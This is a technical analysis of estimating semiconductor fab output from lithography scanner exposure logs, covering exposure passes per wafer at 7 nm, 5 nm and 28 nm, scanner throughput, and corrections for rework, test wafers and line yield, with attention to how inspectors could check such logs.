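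The two totals are harder to reconcile, although both are lower limits and a wafer with 85 passes would satisfy them both. TSMC has shown that N7 uses more masks than N5, and estimates for N5 run from 70 to 81, so AEI's figure looks closer for a TSMC wafer. SMIC's process may differ. It is also unclear whether AEI's 80 steps include the repeated exposures. If they don't, a dozen layers with one to three extra passes each would bring the total to between 92 and 116. The total is closer to the N5 estimates if the 80 steps do include them.

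AEI also estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, which uses EUV for some layers. The figure of 40 immersion passes fits this estimate well. If four EUV passes each replace three to five immersion passes, 20 to 28 of the 40 remain, so the process without EUV needs 1.4 to 2 times as many.

For a 7 nm wafer made without EUV, the best available divisor is about 40 if the log covers only immersion scanners, and 80 or a little more if it covers every scanner. Suppose a fab's immersion scanners log 1,200,000 passes on 7 nm product wafers. Dividing by 40 gives 30,000 wafers. Dividing by 80 gives 15,000, half the right answer. Patel and colleagues divided by 60 in their estimate of SMIC's capacity, deliberately making the cautious assumption that every pass needs the best immersion scanners. They note that older immersion machines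 and dry DUV scanners, which have no water between lens and wafer, can handle some of the 60.

### 5 nm-class wafers without EUV

TSMC's paper on N5 compares five DUV exposures with one EUV exposure for the lowest metal level, M0. SemiWiki interprets the five as one SAQP exposure and four cut exposures. It also notes that the DUV version in the image seems to have a pitch of about 35 nm, while the real N5 layer has a pitch of 28 nm, so reproducing the real layer with DUV may take more than five exposures.

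An N5 wafer uses an estimated 75 masks, with up to 14 EUV passes. If each of those 14 becomes three to five DUV passes and the other 61 passes stay the same, the wafer needs roughly 103 to 131 passes in total, compared with about 80 for a 7 nm wafer.

No one is known to be selling the process these totals describe. SMIC's most advanced process in production is N+3, which Patel and colleagues expected in 2023 to be a 5 nm process with over 130 million transistors per square millimetre. SemiAnalysis has since opened Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on N+3. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026) found 113 million per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, and classified N+3 as a third-generation 7 nm process.

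The teardown showed no sign that SMIC had used EUV. The fins are consistent with a single exposure at a 128 nm pitch followed by SAQP, as in imec's example. M0, at 32.5 nm, also appears to use SAQP, while the next two metal levels, at 38 and 40 nm, appear to use SADP. From the fifth level (M4) up, the pitch is 80 nm or more, so a single immersion exposure can print each level.

N+3's M0 has a pitch 19 percent smaller than N+2's, but SemiWiki estimates that it takes only four or five passes, compared with four on N+2. Its estimates for the three levels above M0 are unchanged, so the lines of the four lowest levels take 14 or 15 passes instead of 14. SemiWiki and STEEL Team and colleagues disagree about whether the second level, M1, uses SAQP or SADP, but this doesn't change how the lines are exposed.

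Whether M0 takes four passes or five depends on the cuts. According to SemiWiki, a fab can make neighbouring lines out of materials that respond to different etching gases. A cut can then overlap the next line without damaging it, so the fab can use larger mask openings and fewer masks. A patent from the Chinese equipment maker SiCarrier describes a 28 nm pitch with three DUV exposures, one for the lines and two for the cuts. Four is more realistic, according to SemiWiki, unless customers accept tighter limits on their designs. A fab could therefore go from five passes to four, or even three, on its densest layer without buying a scanner.

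STEEL Team and colleagues expect that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match N5's density without EUV, but would probably take longer to develop than N+3 and cost more. M1 and M2 would probably both need SAQP. AEI reported in April 2026 that SMIC was developing a 5 nm process. Experts consulted by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, think advances beyond the present 5 nm-class work are unlikely to be economically viable. N+3 is also unproven for AI, and TechInsights, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), expects its yields to be too low for large data-centre chips.

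The finest EUV layers may also need more than two passes. Imec's *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications* describes a flow that uses four EUV masks for a single layer, two for the lines and two for the blocks.

### The same scanners also print 28 nm chips

Any wafer that goes through an EUV scanner in volume production is almost certainly leading-edge logic or recent memory, because EUV is too expensive for anything else. An immersion pass is much weaker evidence of what is on the wafer, because fabs use immersion scanners for 7 nm chips, the less critical layers of 5 nm and 3 nm chips, and 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics.

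Different processes often use the same scanners. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC used ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion scanner, to bring its 7 nm process to over 100,000 wafers a month. SMIC already had more than a hundred DUV scanners of various types in early 2023, and SemiAnalysis noted that it could reassign them between processes. Western governments do not know which process each one serves. A scanner's specification isn't enough to determine this either. According to the *Financial Times*, as cited by TrendForce, SMIC has been testing a Chinese-made scanner, designed for 28 nm, on 7 nm-class chips.

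At 40 passes per wafer, the same 1,200,000 immersion passes correspond to 30,000 wafers at 7 nm. At 28 nm, they would correspond to 100,000 wafers if each wafer took 12 immersion passes. The figure of 12 is an assumption, not a published count. It allows one pass for each of the dozen critical layers that AEI gives for a 7 nm wafer, since most layers at 28 nm are coarse enough for a single exposure.

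| Product | Immersion passes per wafer | Wafers from 1,200,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm without EUV | 40 (estimate) | 30,000 |
| 28 nm, low assumption | 8 | 150,000 |
| 28 nm, central assumption | 12 | 100,000 |
| 28 nm, high assumption | 20 | 60,000 |

The uncertainty in the 28 nm figure is large, but the more serious problem is that the total exposure count alone fits any mixture of the two products, so the fab may have made 30,000 advanced wafers or none.

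The mixture also gives a fab an easy way to hide production. Suppose it declares 100,000 wafers at 28 nm but makes only 90,000. Not making the other 10,000 wafers frees up 120,000 passes, enough for 3,000 wafers at 7 nm. With 60 large dies per wafer, half of them working, that is 90,000 AI chips. The total in the log still matches the declaration exactly. To detect this, an inspector would need a record of which masks the scanners used or how often each wafer came back.

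EUV counts are ambiguous too. A total of 1,200,000 EUV passes could mean 300,000 wafers of N7+, at four passes each, or 48,000 wafers of TSMC's original 3 nm process, at 25 each. That range is wider than the one between 7 nm and 28 nm on immersion scanners. But all of those wafers are leading-edge, so the total alone still shows that the fab is making advanced chips.

Logs from immersion scanners can also omit some of the passes on advanced wafers. The first exposure in SAQP prints lines four times as far apart as the final ones, so a 40 nm pitch starts with lines 160 nm apart. SemiAnalysis calculates that a dry DUV scanner can print these at a k1 of 0.385, well above the physical limit. This would cost more than using immersion, but a government determined to make the chips might pay. An inspector who wants to count every pass on a 7 nm wafer would therefore need logs from the dry scanners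 as well.

The number of fabs to inspect is also growing. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

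## How many passes can a scanner make in a day?

The number and speed of a fab's scanners limit how many passes it can make in a day. ASML rates its main EUV scanner at 220 passes an hour, or almost 5,300 a day if it never stopped. Real scanners make far fewer, and two 2026 estimates for an ordinary day are about 800 and 1,600 passes per scanner.

ASML quotes scanner speeds in wafers per hour, but the same wafer counts again each time it comes back for another layer, so the figure measures passes per hour.

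### Seconds per pass

The time for one pass has a part that occurs once per wafer and a part that repeats for every field:

*seconds per pass = overhead + number of fields × (scan time + step time)*

Scan time is how long the light takes to sweep across one field. Step time is how long the stage takes to slow down, move to the next field and get back up to speed. Overhead is the time between the last field of one wafer and the first field of the next. On a two-stage scanner, it is mostly the time to swap the stages.

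At 220 passes an hour, a pass takes 16.4 seconds. If swapping wafers takes 3 seconds (an assumption, since ASML doesn't publish the figure), the scanner has 13.4 seconds for 96 fields, or 0.14 seconds to scan each field and move to the next.

According to ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, shorter overheads let this immersion scanner, which runs at 295 wafers an hour, process 400 to 500 more wafers a day. At that speed, the increase requires saving only about 0.8 seconds per wafer.

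### How dose and light power set the scan time

Resist needs a certain amount of light energy per unit area, called the dose, which engineers measure in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). A higher dose or a weaker light source means a slower scan:

*scan time = dose × area swept ÷ light power reaching the wafer*

Little power reaches the wafer in EUV lithography because each mirror in the optics absorbs about a third of the light. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) assumes that each mirror reflects 65 percent, so ten mirrors pass about 1.3 percent. Commercial light sources now exceed 400 W, which leaves about 5.4 W at the wafer. Power falls by a larger factor after the mask than before it, since a 250 W source still delivers 50 W to the mask, according to *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021).

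The same paper describes the beam at the mask as a strip about 11 cm wide and 1 cm high. The optics shrink it fourfold, to about 27 by 2.5 mm. The strip has to travel 35.5 mm to expose a 33 mm field fully, so it sweeps just under 10 cm². At 30 mJ/cm², that area needs 0.29 joules, which takes 0.054 seconds to deliver at 5.4 W. The 96 fields need about 5 seconds of light, about a third of the 16.4 seconds.

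The true share is probably higher, because fabs often protect the mask from particles with a pellicle, a very thin membrane that also absorbs light. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the transmission of ASML's current pellicle at just over 90 percent. EUV masks reflect light, so the light crosses the pellicle twice and loses almost a fifth of its power.

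Published speeds for the EXE:5000, ASML's first High-NA scanner, allow a better estimate because they cover two doses. 3DTested's *Intel installs industry's first commercial High-NA EUV lithography tool* gives 185 wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm². Tom's Hardware gives 110 an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* page says the machine is rated at a dose of 50 mJ/cm². Each wafer therefore takes 19.5 seconds at the lower dose and 32.7 at the higher one. The extra 30 mJ/cm² adds 13.3 seconds, or 0.44 seconds for each mJ/cm². At the higher dose, exposure takes about 22 seconds per wafer and everything else takes 10.6.

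The formula gives about 151 wafers an hour for the EXE:5000 at 30 mJ/cm². A roadmap slide that ASML engineers showed at a 2023 conference lists 150 (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023, in *EUV Industrialization*), so the formula seems to work. The slide gives no dose for that machine, but the speeds it lists for standard EUV scanners are the ones ASML quotes at 30 mJ/cm².

### Rated speeds and their conditions

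A scanner's rated speed holds only at the stated dose and field count. ASML rates the older NXE:3400B at 125 or more wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm², with 96 fields of 26 by 33 mm. ASML uses 30 mJ/cm² for later standard machines and 50 mJ/cm² for High-NA machines, so the rated speeds aren't directly comparable.

| Scanner | Type | Rated passes per hour | Stated conditions | Passes in 24 hours at that speed |
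|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | EUV | 160 | 30 mJ/cm², 96 full fields | 3,840 |
| NXE:3800E | EUV | 220 | 30 mJ/cm², 96 full fields | 5,280 |
| EXE:5000 | High-NA EUV | 110 | 50 mJ/cm² | 2,640 |
| EXE:5200B | High-NA EUV | 175 | 50 mJ/cm² | 4,200 |
| NXT:2050i | DUV immersion | 295 | – | 7,080 |
| NXT:2150i | DUV immersion | about 310 | – | about 7,400 |

A dash means that ASML gives the speed without a dose or field count. The speeds for the NXE:3800E and EXE:5200B come from ASML's *Strategic report* (2026), and the doses from its product pages, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* and *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*. The NXE:3600D's speed and the field counts come from Maas and colleagues. The last figure is calculated from the NXT:2100i's speed, which Tom's Hardware puts at 295 wafers per hour, and the 5 percent increase in throughput that ASML claims on its *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* page.

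If a layer on the NXE:3800E needs 60 mJ/cm² instead of 30, and exposure takes half of the original 16.4-second pass, the pass now takes 24.6 seconds and the speed falls from 220 to about 147 passes an hour. If exposure took nearly all of the original time, the speed could fall by as much as half, to 110.

Smaller fields also slow the scanner. A wafer needs 43 percent more fields of 20 by 30 mm than full-size fields. Each scan is slightly shorter, but the light strip is still 27 mm wide, so the scanner blocks the part that falls outside the field. With a 3-second wafer swap, the speed falls to between 160 and 175 wafers per hour.

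Maas and colleagues also assume a clean collector for their 220 figure. The collector is the mirror that gathers light from the glowing tin inside the source, and as it gets dirty, the scanner has less light.

A scanner's model name doesn't determine its speed either. Maas and colleagues report 185 wafers an hour from an NXE:3600D with a more reflective collector, against the model's rating of 160. The NXE:3800E first shipped at 195, according to Tom's Hardware, and ASML has since been upgrading machines already in fabs. ASML's *Strategic report* gives 230 for this model in the chief executive's interview and 220 in the product section. On the EXE:5200B, a High-NA machine, printing a chip in two stitched halves cuts the speed from 175 to 135. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* gives 135 for that machine's acceptance tests, which is probably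 the stitched speed.

These ratings will keep rising. Tom's Hardware lists a standard EUV scanner rated at 260 or more wafers an hour for 2027–2028 and one rated at 330 for 2032–2033. Immersion scanners already installed in China are an exception, because Dutch rules forbid ASML from speeding them up by more than 1 percent.

### From rated speed to a working day

Availability is the share of time a scanner is able to run, and utilisation is the share of time it actually runs. An available scanner may stand idle because no wafers have arrived or because the mask it needs is in another machine. Mask changes also reduce output. Fabs usually move wafers in lots of 25, and an NXE:3800E running at its rated 220 wafers an hour finishes a lot in under 7 minutes. A one-minute pause after each lot to change the mask would lower its average to 192 wafers an hour.

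Calibration and test exposures both take scanner time. Calibrating without a wafer lowers the pass count, while exposing test wafers adds passes to the log that produce no chips. ASML reports that High-NA scanners at Intel have processed over a million wafers, but this count includes wafers used for machine certification and research and development as well as for commercial processors.

Patel's working figure for an EUV scanner is about 75 wafers an hour at 90 percent availability. That is 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours, or about 590,000 passes a year and 1,620 a day. An NXE:3800E running at its rated speed all year would make 1.93 million passes. Patel's annual figure is about 31 percent of that, and 42 percent of the equivalent total for an NXE:3600D.

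A high dose alone is unlikely to explain the gap on the newest machines. At 75 wafers an hour, each pass takes 48 seconds. If exposure takes about 8 of the 16.4 seconds per pass at the rated dose, it would have to take almost 40 seconds at the slower rate, which means a dose of nearly 150 mJ/cm². Patel's 75 more likely includes waiting time or reflects a fleet with many older scanners.

ASML's own field data show what the best machines can do. Maas and colleagues report that an NXE:3600D at a customer's fab first exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day in February 2022, and that one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week that June. Those are 78 and 76 percent of the rated maximum. They are records, though, and the authors also count how many EUV scanners exposed more than 500,000 wafers in a calendar year:

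| Year | Scanners above 500,000 wafers |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1 |
| 2021 | 15 |
| 2022 | 51 |

ASML had shipped 127 of these scanners by the end of 2021, so about 40 percent passed the mark in 2022. The fleet average was lower, at roughly 340,000. Patel's 590,000 would have been a good result that year but is more believable as an average for 2026, now that fabs have faster machines and more practice.

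TSMC has published its scanner output only as ratios. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*, reports that TSMC's daily wafer output per EUV scanner doubled between 2019 and 2023. TSMC credits changes to the dose and the resist, and pellicles that last four times as long. Its tenfold increase in scanners, with each making twice as many passes, should give 20 times as many EUV wafers, but TSMC claims 30 times as many. One possible reason is that several of the 2019 scanners arrived late in the year and were little used.

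EUV scanners have improved greatly since the early machines. Photonics Media's *EUV Exposure Tool* (2016) reported more than 1,200 wafers a day at one customer, with a peak of 1,488. Five scanners had averaged over 80 percent availability for four weeks, then a notable result. High-NA machines are now at a similar stage, and Bits&Chips reports that their availability is still below that of mature production equipment.

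Immersion scanners get closer to their ratings. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* states that its latest machines have run more than 6,000 wafers in a day, about 85 percent of their rated 295 an hour. A 7 nm process without EUV needs an estimated 40 immersion passes per wafer, so one scanner at that pace could support 150 wafers a day, or about 55,000 a year.

### What an order from SK hynix implies

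Frederick Chen, who writes about lithography, has tried to work out the real speed of EUV scanners from a purchase. On 24 March 2026, the Korean memory maker SK hynix disclosed an order for nearly 12 trillion won (about $8 billion) of EUV scanners from ASML. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, takes this to be about 40 NXE:3800 machines. He assumes that SK hynix will use half of them to add 100,000 wafers a month of its newest DRAM by early 2027, and that each wafer takes five EUV passes. The calculation is:

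*100,000 wafers × 5 passes ÷ 20 scanners ÷ 30 days = 833 passes per scanner per day*

At 80 percent uptime, that is 43 wafers an hour, a fifth of the rated speed.

This figure is only the number of passes each scanner has to make. Chen estimates how many a scanner can make by asking why SK hynix would use 20 scanners instead of 15. With 15, each would need to make 1,111 passes a day, or 58 an hour at 80 percent uptime. If the machines could do that, the other five would be unnecessary. He concludes that the true speed is below about 50 wafers an hour, probably because of very high doses. Alternatively, uptime or utilisation may be around 20 percent or lower.

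The weakness is that SK hynix never said it would use 20. Chen got that number by halving his own estimate of the order, so the question of why the company chose 20 over 15 is about his assumption and not about any decision SK hynix made. The result is inversely proportional to the assumed number of scanners, so halving that number doubles the passes each one has to make:

| New scanners used for the expansion | Passes per scanner per day | Passes per hour at 80% uptime |
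|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,333 | 174 |
| 10 | 1,667 | 87 |
| 15 | 1,111 | 58 |
| 20 | 833 | 43 |
| 30 | 556 | 29 |

With 10 scanners, the answer is almost exactly Patel's 1,620.

The order is also probably smaller than 40. CNA's *SK Hynix to buy $8 billion in ASML chipmaking tools* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 machines by an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein. According to Asia Today's *“AI 메모리 생산 확대”…SK하이닉스, 12조 규모 EUV 장비 도입* (2026), the order's price includes installation and modification costs, so dividing it by the price of a scanner overestimates the number of scanners. Half of 30 is 15, the number Chen considered too few.

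Chen's guess that half the machines will have arrived is sensible. Deliveries run in stages to the end of 2027, so if they are evenly spaced, about half will be in place by early that year. But CNA reports that the scanners are meant for two plants, and some may go to existing lines. SK hynix's previous DRAM generation takes four EUV passes and the new one takes five, so each wafer the company converts from the old generation needs an extra pass but doesn't add to the 100,000. Counting those passes would raise the estimate. SK hynix's existing scanners could do some of the work for the new wafers, which would lower it.

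The other big assumption is that SK hynix buys scanners only when it needs them, which is hard to accept for 2026. ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners and, according to Tom's Hardware, shipped 48 in 2025, so this one order equals most of a year's output. DonanımHaber's *SK Hynix'ten ASML'e rekor sipariş* (2026) quotes an analyst at the Dutch bank ING who thinks SK hynix brought the order forward to secure machines before its rivals could.

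In October 2026, ASML warned that it might not meet demand in 2027 and 2028 even after raising capacity by 30 percent in each year, according to Nam's *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). Customers were already showing interest in orders for 2029 and 2030. By November, Samsung and SK hynix were competing for delivery slots, according to Eastmoney's *存储双雄争夺EUV光刻机 以支撑先进DRAM扩产 单家投资上限接近千亿* (2026). A company that buys scanners early will have more than its current output requires, so Chen's method will underestimate how many passes each one can make in a day.

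His figure of 833 passes a day is therefore better read as a minimum. If SK hynix adds 100,000 wafers a month using no more than 20 scanners, each scanner has to make at least that many. The figure isn't absurd, since it comes to about 300,000 passes a year per scanner, not far below the fleet average for 2022. But that fleet had slower machines, and most of the doubts about the estimate suggest that the real number is higher.

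### Capping output and checking a log

An inspector without an exposure log can use scanner speed to set an upper limit on output. Ten NXE:3800E scanners at their rated speed could complete 19.3 million passes a year, enough for about 960,000 wafers at 20 EUV passes each. At Patel's rate, they would make about 300,000 wafers. The earlier ceiling of about 600,000 for a ten-scanner fab falls between these figures because it is based on 160 wafers an hour and 84 percent availability.

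The gap between the rated speed and Patel's rate matters if a treaty limits output by limiting scanners. To be certain that a fab makes no more than roughly 300,000 wafers a year, regulators would have to assume the rated speed and allow only three scanners. At Patel's rate, the fab would need ten scanners to make that many wafers, so with three it would make 70 percent fewer. If regulators allowed ten, a fab that ran them near their rated speed could make three times the limit.

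When a log exists, an inspector can use the formula to test whether it is physically possible. If each entry records the time, dose and number of fields, the formula gives a minimum duration for every pass. A log with 6,000 passes in one day on an NXE:3800E, at 30 mJ/cm² and 96 fields each, is either false or from a machine with an upgrade the inspector doesn't know about. A daily total without doses is a weaker check, because a scanner can exceed its rated speed when the dose is low. Timing one lot of wafers on the fab floor would show how fast the machine runs.

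This test catches invented passes much more easily than missing ones, because a log with missing passes looks like the log of an idle scanner. Suppose a log shows Patel's 1,620 passes in a day. At the rated speed, an NXE:3800E could do that work in 7.4 hours. If the log also shows that each pass used 60 mJ/cm², the work takes about 11 hours. The fab would still have to account for the other 13 with maintenance records, mask changes and gaps in the wafer supply. In any hours it couldn't explain, the scanner could have printed wafers that never appeared in the log.

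## How many passes go to rework, test wafers and development?

Repeat exposures, test wafers and development work add passes to a scanner's log without adding finished wafers. These passes probably make up 5 to 10 percent of the total in a mature fab, and could make up a third or more in a fab that is still working out a new process. Both estimates rest partly on assumptions, because the most useful public numbers are industry targets from 2005 and 2007.

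### Rework

After each exposure, the fab washes away part of the resist and measures the pattern that remains. It checks overlay, which is how far the new pattern landed from its intended position over the previous one, and linewidth, which shows whether the dose and focus were right. If either is outside its limits, the fab strips off the resist, coats the wafer again and repeats the exposure with the same mask.

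Rework is possible because the resist is only a stencil, and nothing underneath it has changed yet. After etching or implanting, the fab can't move a trench that is 5 nm out of place or take ions back out of the silicon. *An integrated dispatching rule with on‐line rework consideration in wafer fabrication* (2009) describes lithography as the only area of a fab that allows rework. Lithography is also the usual bottleneck, so each repeated pass takes the place of a useful one. When a fab splits a layer between two masks, it can redo the second exposure, but it can't correct any error already etched from the first.

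The amount of rework depends on how a fab decides that a wafer has failed. According to Mack (2023), the chief technology officer of the measurement firm Fractilia, fabs use overlay measurements to predict how many chips they would lose, and rework the wafers if the loss is too high. Engineers use the same measurements to adjust the scanner for the repeat exposure and later lots, so rework should become rarer as a fab gains experience with a process.

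The usual overlay test adds three standard deviations to the average error. A wafer with an average error of 1 nm and a standard deviation of 0.5 nm scores 2.5 nm, and fails if the limit is 2.4 nm, even if nearly all its dies are within the limit. Lopez-Gomez, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *An alternative to M+3S overlay dispositioning metric*, argue that this test, which the industry has used for over 20 years, leads to poor rework decisions. They propose counting the dies within the limit and report that this reduces rework. A fab that switched tests would therefore log fewer passes for the same output.

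Rework is easy to recognise in a log that identifies wafers and masks, because the same wafer is exposed twice with the same mask and no other layer in between. In double patterning, by contrast, the second exposure uses a different mask and comes after an etch. If the log identifies only lots, the sign of rework is a small batch that follows a full one, because usually only some of the 25 wafers failed. Rework can't be identified from a total exposure count alone.

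Rework rates for leading-edge fabs are not public. Semiconductor Digest's *Process Watch* reports that better measuring equipment in the lithography area can cut unnecessary rework by 0.1 percent. If that means 0.1 percent of all passes, the reduction is 1,000 passes in a log of a million, but this is little help in estimating how much rework remains. The calculations below assume that a mature fab repeats 2 percent of its product passes and a fab ramping up a new process repeats 10 percent.

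If a wafer needs 80 passes and each has an independent 2 percent chance of failing, about 80 percent of wafers will need at least one repeat. Failures probably cluster in particular lots, which would lower that share, but a month's log with no repeats would still be suspicious.

It is unclear whether an EUV layer needs more rework than an immersion layer. Finer patterns tolerate less overlay error, which should increase rework. But EUV also produces more random errors, and although exposing the wafer again can correct a shift of the whole pattern, it replaces one set of random errors with another. Most of those random errors therefore show up as dead chips rather than extra passes. *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), from the IEEE's IRDS roadmap, describes features that vary, and sometimes go missing or merge, even when the mask shapes are identical. Semiconductor Engineering's *Managing Yield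 With EUV Lithography And Stochastics* cites an ASML estimate that overlay causes only about a third of the error in where a feature's edges land, and that local errors, which differ from feature to feature, are the largest cause.

### Send-ahead wafers

When a fab is unsure of its settings, for example after maintenance or on a new product, it may expose one wafer of a lot first. It measures that wafer, corrects the scanner and then runs the other 24. In the log, this looks like a single wafer, a pause, and then the rest of the lot with the same mask.

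A send-ahead wafer is normally a product wafer, so if it passes inspection, it takes time but adds no passes. If it fails, the fab reworks it, which adds one pass instead of the 25 needed to rework the whole lot. An analyst should count that pass as rework and not add a separate allowance for send-ahead wafers.

The extra passes depend on how often a fab changes masks. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2005), part of the chip industry's joint technology roadmap at the time, gives an average of 40 wafers between mask changes in 2005 and projects a drop to 20 by 2009 and 13 by 2019, as fabs make more products in smaller batches. If every mask change needed a send-ahead wafer that had to be exposed again, extra passes would come to 2.5 percent at 40 wafers per change and almost 8 percent at 13. Fabs don't need one at every change. A plant that makes a few AI chip designs in large numbers should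 spend a smaller share of its passes on these wafers than one that makes hundreds of designs.

### Monitor wafers and new masks

Fabs also run monitor wafers, which they never intend to sell. On scanners, these are mostly for checking focus, dose and contamination. To check focus and dose, the fab exposes a test pattern, measures it and adjusts the machine. To check contamination, it may load a clean wafer, unload it and count the particles. That wafer is not exposed, so it is not a pass, although a counter on the wafer stage would include it.

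A good log would show monitor passes at regular intervals, with masks that belong to no product, but the test wafers may be harder to track. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), an article from an industry research group, reports that fabs tracked product wafers closely and automatically but moved test wafers by hand with minimal tracking. Fabs also reused test wafers, sometimes for a different purpose, or sent them out for reclaiming. The article recommends marking each test wafer with a permanent ID, as fabs do with product wafers. An inspector would want this too, because they could otherwise count one test wafer as several or miss it.

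Some monitor passes run on a fixed schedule, so their share of the log rises when the scanner is less busy. If a scanner makes 80 monitor passes every day, they are 5 percent of the log at Patel's 1,620 passes a day, but almost 10 percent at the 833 a day that Chen inferred for SK hynix.

A new mask also needs test exposures. The fab prints one or more wafers and looks for defects that appear at the same place in every field, since those come from the mask. According to slides from the EUVL Workshop (2018), a conference on EUV lithography, without a pellicle good enough for mass production, fabs had to hold wafers while they checked the masks. A defective mask meant rework and a halt to production while the fab cleaned it. Pellicles have improved since, so the 2018 account probably overstates the disruption in today's fabs.

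According to the slides, the delays hurt low- and medium-volume products most. Test-wafer passes also add proportionally more to the total for these products. If each of a chip's 80 masks needs three test wafers, the full set takes 240 passes. That is 0.03 percent of the 800,000 passes needed for 10,000 product wafers, but 3 percent of the 8,000 passes needed for 100 wafers.

### Development lots

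Development lots are harder to separate from production because they can go through every layer of the real process, and their passes look the same as product passes. The best clues are the mask set and the lot's label in the fab's records.

A lot's speed can also help show whether it is ordinary production. ITRS notes that fabs can give new product lots priority. Its 2005 figures are 1.6 days per mask layer for an ordinary lot and 0.33 days for the most urgent lots, which contain about five wafers. At 80 layers, that is 128 days for an ordinary lot and 26 for an urgent one. A small lot that moves five times as fast as ordinary lots is probably not ordinary production itself, though a fab may also rush a customer's order.

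Development can account for anywhere from almost zero to 100 percent of passes. The 30,000 High-NA wafers that SemiAnalysis reported at Intel are at the upper extreme, so dividing them by a pass count would give an estimate of chips that Intel never made.

### What the roadmaps give for test wafers

The ITRS roadmap set two targets for test wafers, which it calls non-product wafers. One compares the new test wafers a fab uses with the product wafers it starts. The other compares test-wafer runs with product-wafer runs on the fab's machines, including runs with reused wafers. The 2005 edition gives these targets for fabs that use 300 mm wafers, with later columns assuming a move to 450 mm wafers that hasn't happened:

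| Year | Smallest DRAM half-pitch | New test wafers per 100 product wafers started | Test-wafer runs per 100 product-wafer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 80 nm | under 14 | 10 |
| 2007 | 65 nm | under 12 | 7 |
| 2009 | 50 nm | under 11 | 5 |
| 2011 | 40 nm | under 10 | 5 |
| 2014 | 28 nm | under 9 | 5 |

The last column is the one to use with an exposure count. The other can give a badly wrong estimate, because a product wafer makes dozens of passes and a test wafer may make only a few. For example, a fab that starts 10,000 product wafers with 80 passes each and buys 1,400 test wafers has a test-wafer ratio of 14 percent. If each test wafer makes five passes, test wafers account for less than 1 percent of the passes in the log. If the fab reuses them until each has made 50 passes, they account for 8 percent.

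The last column is relative to product wafers rather than to all wafers, so it also needs a small conversion. Five test runs per 100 product runs are 5 of 105 runs, or 4.8 percent, and ten are 10 of 110, or 9.1 percent.

ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2007) keeps the same targets, 7 percent until 2008 and 5 percent from 2009 to 2022, but narrows the definition to test wafers that the equipment itself requires, and assumes that machines run at their planned utilisation. The 5 percent therefore excludes development lots, and a half-idle fab could easily exceed it. It also covers all of a fab's process machines, so the share on scanners could be higher or lower.

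These are targets, and nobody set them with EUV in mind. The 2005 edition expects an immersion-era 193 nm scanner to process 5,300 good wafers a week, fewer than ASML's latest immersion machines have run in a single day. IRDS (2023), the successor to ITRS, still lists test wafers and the production time they take up among the industry's difficult challenges through 2028. A mature EUV fab's true figure could be 3 percent or 8 percent and still be consistent with these sources. For a new process, there isn't even a rough published figure.

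### Scrapped wafers

Fabs scrap some product wafers before they leave the fab. In his course notes *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, Leachman (2014) attributes these losses either to physical damage from mishandling or to processing errors, such as a skipped step, a wrong recipe or a machine out of control. Fabs catch the errors either at inspections during processing or in an electrical test, which they almost always run just before the wafer leaves the fab, so a wafer that fails this test has already made all its passes.

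The amount of scanner work wasted on a scrapped wafer depends on how soon the fab notices the problem. Price, Sutherland and Sherman give the example of a fab that inspects wafers at the start and end of a block of four process steps. If a machine goes wrong just after the first inspection, the damaged wafers go through several more steps, and many lots can follow them before anyone notices. More frequent inspection would save scanner time as well as wafers.

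In a log that identifies each wafer, a scrapped wafer stops appearing. If wafers normally return to the scanner every day or two and one has been missing for a month, the fab has probably scrapped it, although it may be on hold.

If Y is the line yield and f is the share of its passes that a scrapped wafer completes on average, the number of finished wafers is:

*finished wafers = (product passes ÷ passes per wafer) × Y ÷ (Y + (1 − Y) × f)*

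Suppose the product passes are enough for 10,000 complete wafers and the line yield is 95 percent. If the fab finds every bad wafer at the final test, f is 1 and the fab finishes 9,500 good wafers. If it finds them halfway through on average, f is 0.5 and it finishes about 9,740. Multiplying by line yield alone gives 9,500 in both cases.

Leading-edge chipmakers don't publish their line yields. The example below assumes a line yield of 98 percent for a mature fab and 90 percent for a ramping one, and that scrapped wafers in both are halfway through processing. These figures exclude die yield losses.

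### The correction for a mature fab and a ramping one

Suppose the fab makes a share t of all its passes on non-product wafers, and repeats a share r of its product passes. Removing the non-product wafers leaves (1 − t) of the total. That remainder contains 1 + r passes for every one the product needed, so:

*product passes = total passes × (1 − t) ÷ (1 + r)*

The share t includes development lots and repeats on test wafers. The passes per wafer in the next step should exclude rework, which the calculation would otherwise subtract twice. Both r and t must cover the same scanners as the log.

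| | Mature fab | Ramping fab |
|---|---|---|
| Total passes in the log | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Non-product share, t | 5% | 30% |
| Rework share, r | 2% | 10% |
| Product passes | 931,000 | 636,000 |
| Equivalent wafers at 80 passes each | 11,640 | 7,950 |
| Line yield | 98% | 90% |
| Finished wafers | 11,520 | 7,540 |

The mature fab's 5 percent is close to a published figure, the ITRS target of 4.8 percent after conversion, but the other shares are assumptions. The table is based on steady production, so it overstates a ramping fab's output in its early months.

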